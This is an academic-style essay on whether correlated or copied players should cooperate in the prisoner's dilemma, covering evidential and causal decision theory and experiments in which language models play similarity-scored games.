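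Koberinski and colleagues reply that causal theorists need not treat the answers this way, and that the argument relies on assumptions about chance that experiments have refuted. Schwarz makes the same objection to Ahmed's book on the subject. The reply seems right about the bets, since it would be strange for a theory of rational choice to make people ignore such well-established frequencies. It is less clear that the reply applies to Row, because Row's choice is one of the two matching events, whereas the person betting on the devices produces neither answer and her choice of bet is no evidence about what the answers will be.

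### What the player believes about causes

So far Row has known what the laws are. Bonanno himself thinks the actual laws don't affect whether her choice is rational, because she can act only on what she believes about them. Ann is not irrational to turn on the tap marked "hot", although she will get cold water. Similarly, Row can rationally defect against the computer that copies her if she believes it will defect whatever she does.

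By the same principle, cooperation can be rational. Bonanno describes a definition by Oliver Board, on which a player is rational if she does not believe that she would have done better with another choice. Suppose Row cooperates, expects Column to cooperate, and believes that he would defect if she did. If she is wrong and he would have cooperated anyway, she has missed a payoff of 3, but she is still rational by Board's definition. The usual definition keeps Row's beliefs about Column fixed while she compares her options. Board proved that the two definitions agree if and only if players believe in causal independence.

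Row's cooperation is rational only if she evaluates each choice using the beliefs that go with it. Eduardo Zambrano's definition lets her beliefs change when she imagines defecting, but then uses the new beliefs to evaluate both options. If she comes to expect that Column will defect, she would get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so her cooperation is still irrational under this definition.

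Bonanno thinks the quantum scenario is one reason to accept that a rational player may have such beliefs. He finds a less exotic reason in the work of the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who suggests that the players' choices may have a common cause. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* develops the suggestion. A player's choice is caused by her beliefs and desires, which may share a source with the other player's, so the two choices may be statistically dependent even though neither causes the other. Bonanno adds that game theorists already accept that a third party may believe the players' choices are correlated. In an example by Robert Aumann, an observer who knows that two players went to the same business school may expect them to act alike without knowing what the school taught them.

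Bonanno concludes that Row's beliefs may be "implausible or farfetched" but are "not necessarily irrational". This persuasively defends *expecting* a match. But Aumann's observer only predicts what two other people will do, while Row has to decide what to do herself. If she and Column went to the same business school, nothing she does now will change what it taught them. A causal reasoner can accept that their choices are correlated, treat both the school's teaching and Column's choice as fixed, and defect.

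### "If I do" and "if I were to do"

Bonanno also questions whether a deliberating player should think about what *would* happen at all. In the models described so far, a player knows her own choice in every state. In CC, Row already knows that she cooperates, so she can only think about defecting as contrary to fact. Several philosophers and economists regard this as a mistake, since someone who knows what she will do has nothing left to decide. Isaac Levi's slogan is that "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, Gilboa (1993) reaches a similar view by considering the argument that identical rational players should cooperate. He warns against building knowledge of one's own choice into a formal account of decision, but he allows predictions about one's later choices, since people can be quite sure that they won't decide to jump out of a window tomorrow.

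Bonanno prefers models that describe what a player believes before she chooses. In such a model, Row considers both CC and DD possible. She can reason with the ordinary conditionals "if I cooperate, he will cooperate" and "if I defect, he will defect", without having to ask which state is most similar to the actual one. Given these beliefs, she is rational if she cooperates and irrational if she defects.

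Keith DeRose argued in 2010 that these "if I do" conditionals, which grammarians call indicative, are the right ones for deliberation. According to DeRose, people say "if I were to leave at four" instead of "if I leave at four" to call attention to the possibility that they won't. Bonanno agrees that the two forms convey different information. Someone who says "if I leave at four" treats the question as still open.

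This seems to help the cooperator, but relying on indicative conditionals can lead to bad decisions. *Deliberationally useless conditionals* discusses this problem, which is familiar from causal decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, "if I take only the opaque box, I will get a million" is a reasonable prediction, but causal decision theorists deny that it is a reason to leave the thousand behind.

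DeRose answers that a conditional is unsuitable for deliberation if it depends on backtracking, which means reasoning from an act to its earlier causes and then forward to their other effects. Row backtracks if she thinks, "If I defect, that will be because of how I am made, and Column is made the same way, so he will defect too." DeRose's test therefore excludes the conditional she would need to cooperate with an ordinary replica. *Deliberationally useless conditionals* disputes that backtracking is what makes such conditionals misleading. Replying to another critic, DeRose (2012) maintains that "if I do" and "if I were to do" differ in literal content in ways that matter to deliberation. If so, Row can consistently accept "if I defect, he will defect" and reject "if I were to defect, he would defect".

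The test's result is less obvious if the players' choices match the way the entangled particles do. No shared instructions would explain the match, so Row would use a law to infer Column's choice directly from her own, without reasoning back to a shared past. DeRose's ban on backtracking would then give her no reason to disregard the conditional.

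## What the verdict means for copied and similar AI agents

Bonanno does not say that Bicchieri and Green discuss AI, so applying their distinction to AI agents is an inference from the essay. Software is a natural place to apply it because a developer can easily make two players that must choose alike.

Suppose two machines run the same program. The program is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output, and both copies receive an identical description of the prisoner's dilemma. Each copy aims only at its own payoff, and the machines are too far apart for a signal to pass between them before both have chosen. Unless a machine malfunctions, both copies will cooperate or both will defect.

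### Two copies of one program

The copies' choices match without either affecting the other, as in Bicchieri and Green's analogy with entangled particles. Unlike the particles, the copies carry a shared list of answers in their code. The match can therefore be explained by the developer having copied that code, without quantum mechanics or any later influence between the machines.

The worry about signalling also doesn't apply to the copies. To send a message through Column, Row would have to know something that Column didn't. But then the two would have different inputs, so they would no longer be guaranteed to match.

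The laws of nature alone don't guarantee the match either. They allow the developer to load a different program onto one machine, or a stray fault to change one copy's output. So by Bicchieri and Green's definition a mismatch is still nomically possible, and the copies are in the same position as Leslie's double. Narrowing the definition to hold the code and inputs fixed along with the laws would exclude too much, because a deterministic program then has only one possible output. If both copies are going to defect, mutual cooperation is as impossible as a mismatch. To exclude mismatches but keep both matching outcomes possible, we have to require that the copies run the same code but let that code vary.

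Causal reasoners object to this step. A difference in Row's code would have carried over to Column's only if it had existed before the copying, and Row chooses after the copying. Causal reasoners therefore treat Column's output as fixed and defect. An evidential reasoner cooperates because the copies' moves are certain to match whichever move Row makes, regardless of why they match.

The case raises some difficulty for causal decision theory. Suppose Row is a causal reasoner and 99 per cent sure that Column will defect. It values cooperating at 0.02 and defecting at 1.02, although it knows that if it cooperates, it will get 2. A causal theorist can answer that the two figures measure what each move adds, given whatever Column does, rather than predicting what Row will get. That answer is consistent. Another familiar causal reply, that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, applies less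 easily here, because no outside party rewards the players and a cooperating pair does better because of what its own two members do.

Being unable to tell which copy it is doesn't help Row either, since defecting adds one unit to its own payoff in both cases. Whom the copies work for matters much more. Howard considers players with a common interest, such as biological relatives, and adds their payoffs together. Two cooperators then produce a total of 4, a mixed pair 3 and two defectors 2. Cooperating is now the dominant choice, so causal and evidential reasoners both choose it. The same holds for two copies working for one user who collects both payoffs. The dilemma remains for copies with separate interests, such as agents bargaining for different customers.

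### When the copies are less alike

Most AI agents today run on language models, which usually pick each word partly at random, so two copies with the same prompt have the same probability of cooperating but may make different moves. If Row knows that their shared program cooperates half the time, its own move is no evidence about Column's, and even an evidential reasoner should defect. But suppose Row thinks the program is equally likely to cooperate 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time. Row's move is then evidence about the program, and the chance that Column makes the same move, given Row's, is 82 per cent. This is above the 75 per cent threshold for Howard's payoffs, so an evidential reasoner cooperates.

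Different inputs also weaken the match. One agent may have a cautious user, or may learn that the other has already chosen. If both can search the web, they may get different results and diverge partway through. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) say an exact copy requires the same underlying model, the same quantization (the rounding of a model's internal numbers), the same surrounding software and the same instructions. Their experiment gives each player a number, so even two runs of one model in different positions get slightly different prompts.

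Different models can still resemble each other, because companies train them on overlapping data. Kundu and colleagues cite research that found that models from different companies make similar errors and are similarly vulnerable to attacks. Like Aumann's business school graduates, such models are more likely to make the same choice because they share a background, but they could still choose differently.

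### Programs that detect a likeness

None of these agents can inspect the other. Howard's MIRROR program can read its opponent's code, and it cooperates only when that code is identical to its own. It compares the text of the two programs rather than simulating its opponent, because if both programs ran simulations, each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish. Howard's version stores a second copy of its own instructions as data, which lets it check whether the opponent consists of the same instructions followed by the same data.

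Even a trivial edit can make the comparison fail. If a programmer inserts a few spaces into one line and adjusts the stored copy to match, the new program recognises itself but defects against the original. Howard suggests comparing only the subroutine that plays the prisoner's dilemma, so that otherwise different programs could cooperate. He thinks that cooperating more widely without inviting exploitation remains a real problem.

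In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) let each agent see a single number instead of the other's code. Two principals each submit a policy for the agent that plays on their behalf. Each agent then observes a noisy measure of how different the two policies are, and acts as its policy prescribes for that value. In their simplest example, each policy is a threshold, and the agent cooperates if the observed difference is no greater than its threshold and defects otherwise. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

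If both principals submit a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose Row's principal lowers her threshold to 0.9. Each agent now observes a number between 0.1 and 1.1. Row defects when its number exceeds 0.9, which happens 20 per cent of the time, and Column defects when its number exceeds 1, which happens 10 per cent of the time. With Howard's payoffs, Row gains 0.2 on average from its own defections and loses 0.2 from Column's, so its principal gains nothing. If Column's cooperation were worth 3 to Row instead of 2, Row's principal would lose 0.1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. So is mutual defection, which results if both principals submit thresholds of 0 or less.

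Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, an equilibrium can produce any outcome in which each player gets at least what she could secure against a hostile opponent. These outcomes can be lopsided, with one player always cooperating while the other cooperates two-thirds of the time, for example. Under stricter conditions, including a measure that is lowest for copies and treats the players symmetrically, the best equilibrium in games like this one gives both players the same payoff.

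Neural networks didn't find cooperative policies easily. The researchers trained pairs of networks against each other in a more complex version of the game, where the payoff is −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. Without preparation, the networks generally ended up defecting in all 26 runs. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

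Like MIRROR, these policies change the game, because what one side submits affects what the other agent does. A causal reasoner who must submit a program or a policy can therefore choose MIRROR, or a threshold of 1, for ordinary causal reasons. Oesterheld and colleagues say they avoid the philosophical issues by taking the principals' point of view. So neither proposal shows that the symmetry argument works in the original game.

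The developer with two machines is in a similar position to the principals. If she wants both copies to do well, she should write a program that cooperates, because her decision causes both outputs. A copy that is already running affects only its own output.

### Telling language models how similar they are

Kundu and colleagues tested a setup closer to the original dilemma. They gave language models a score for how similar the other player was, and the models could not change that score by what they did next. The score may change what a player should believe about the other, but it doesn't let either player influence the other.

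The researchers used Howard's payoffs and instructed nine models to maximise their own points. The moves were neutrally labelled A0 and A1, and each model had to give a probability for each. In the main condition, the prompt gave a percentage for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's own, "meaning, this is how similar you and the other agent reason" when facing the same problem. It added that both agents were independently maximising their own points and that both saw this information. The researchers raised the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and collected ten responses at each level. They had dropped an earlier wording, which just called the players similar, because the models interpreted it in at least three ways.

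| Model | Similarity not mentioned | As the score rises from 0 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Defect | Switch sharply to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Defect | Move gradually to full cooperation |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects | Moves to full cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Reaches 70 per cent cooperation at a score of 80, then falls to zero |
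| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects | Defects at every score |
| GPT-4o | Randomises | Randomises, cooperating slightly more often |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also sometimes cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable.

The researchers had another language model check the models' written reasoning for 17 possible justifications. Maximising one's own payoff was important for every model, and concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Appeals to "superrationality", the idea that symmetric players will probably reach the same decision, became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96 per cent of responses. The usual justification for cooperating was a version of the symmetry argument, although written reasoning may not reveal what produced a model's choice.

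A player certain of a match could also defect. In one response at a score of 100 per cent, GPT-5.4 mini gives the standard reply to Davis, that defecting is better against either move and that the other player will therefore reason the same way and defect too.

Responses that calculated an expected payoff interpreted the score in different ways. In one example at 80 per cent, Claude Haiku 4.5 calculated a payoff of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. It treated the score as the chance of a match whichever move it made, which gives the 75 per cent threshold. More often, the models assumed that the other player would copy their decision with the stated probability and otherwise choose independently, usually to defect. If the independent choice is to defect, a score of 60 per cent makes cooperating worth 1.2 and defecting 1, and the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

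### The similarity-based equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a formal definition. Let *b* be the probability one player assigns to the other making the same change of strategy if she changes hers. Two players who follow the same strategy are in a *b*-similarity equilibrium if neither expects to gain by changing, given that the other makes the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keeps the current strategy. When *b* is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

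With Howard's payoffs, the threshold follows from two comparisons:

- A player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection expects 1*b* + 3(1 − *b*) = 3 − 2*b*. This is more than 2 only if *b* is below 1/2.
- A player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation expects 2*b*. This is more than 1 only if *b* is above 1/2.

Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium at scores below 1/2, and mutual cooperation is the only one above 1/2. The researchers also made cooperation more rewarding by raising the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 and then 10, and the payoff for lone defection to 6 and then 11. These changes lower the threshold to 1/5 and then 1/10. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma responded much as the definition predicts, and almost always cooperated once the score reached a point between 10 and 30 per cent. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 doesn't change the threshold,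 and it didn't qualitatively change the models' choices. Gemini's switch from defection to cooperation also became sharper with more reasoning effort.

The definition worked less well with more players. In a public goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute one unit to a pool, which grows by half before they share it equally. The threshold is again 1/2, but only Gemini cooperated at high rates once the score reached 60 per cent. DeepSeek and Gemma never exceeded 42 per cent cooperation, and Claude never cooperated.

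The other three games gave mixed results. In the Traveler's Dilemma, where two sellers can undercut each other's prices, no equilibrium meets the definition when *b* is between 2/5 and 1/2. DeepSeek, which otherwise cooperated at high scores, mostly defected there at a score of 100 per cent. In Stag Hunt, where cooperating is already the best reply to a cooperator, the models mainly treated low scores as a warning against cooperating. In Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, most models gave way about 90 per cent of the time without a score, and usually more often with one.

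For exact copies, *b* is 1, and the players must use whichever strategy is best when everyone uses it. With Howard's payoffs, that strategy is to always cooperate. If the payoff for defecting alone were 5, it would be to cooperate three-quarters of the time, as in the earlier calculation for players who randomise.

This result shows what copies will do *if* each treats its own change of strategy as a change by both. Evidential and causal reasoners disagree about whether copies should reason this way, and the definition assumes the evidential answer. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that a causal decision theorist who regards the similarity as mere correlation will defect whatever the score, and that they are unlikely to settle how an ideally rational agent should choose.

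### When a score is a reason

Kundu and colleagues mention Anthropic's finding, in its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tend to have attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. This finding may help predict what future agents will do, but it is weak evidence about which decision theory is right, since a model may have picked up the attitude from its training data.

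Some of the cooperation in the study was hard to justify even on the evidential theory. A score of 70 per cent similar means the same as "30% different", yet when scores were worded as differences, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. In another test, the researchers attributed the score to one of ten sources, ranging from questions about Newcomb-like problems to career interests. Two of the sources were coin tosses and die rolls that an outside process had assigned to each agent, so matching results were no evidence of how an agent would play. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score reached 100 per cent. The prompt did still describe the agents' decision-making as similar, which partly excuses a model that took this at face value, but it also urged the models to think hard about how relevant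 the source was.

The researchers then computed real similarity scores for pairs of models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models' answers rarely agreed. When the researchers used the rate of agreement as the score, the models almost always defected and averaged a payoff of 1.02. When each model instead judged its similarity to the other from the other's answers and reasoning, without seeing its own answers, the average rose to 1.62. The models and the game were the same in both cases, so the higher payoff came from the scoring method, not from greater similarity between the models.

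A high similarity score can also be wrong about whether two agents will make the same choice. At a stated similarity of 100 per cent, DeepSeek cooperated and GPT-5.4 mini defected. If they played each other with that score, DeepSeek would get 0 and GPT-5.4 mini would get 3.
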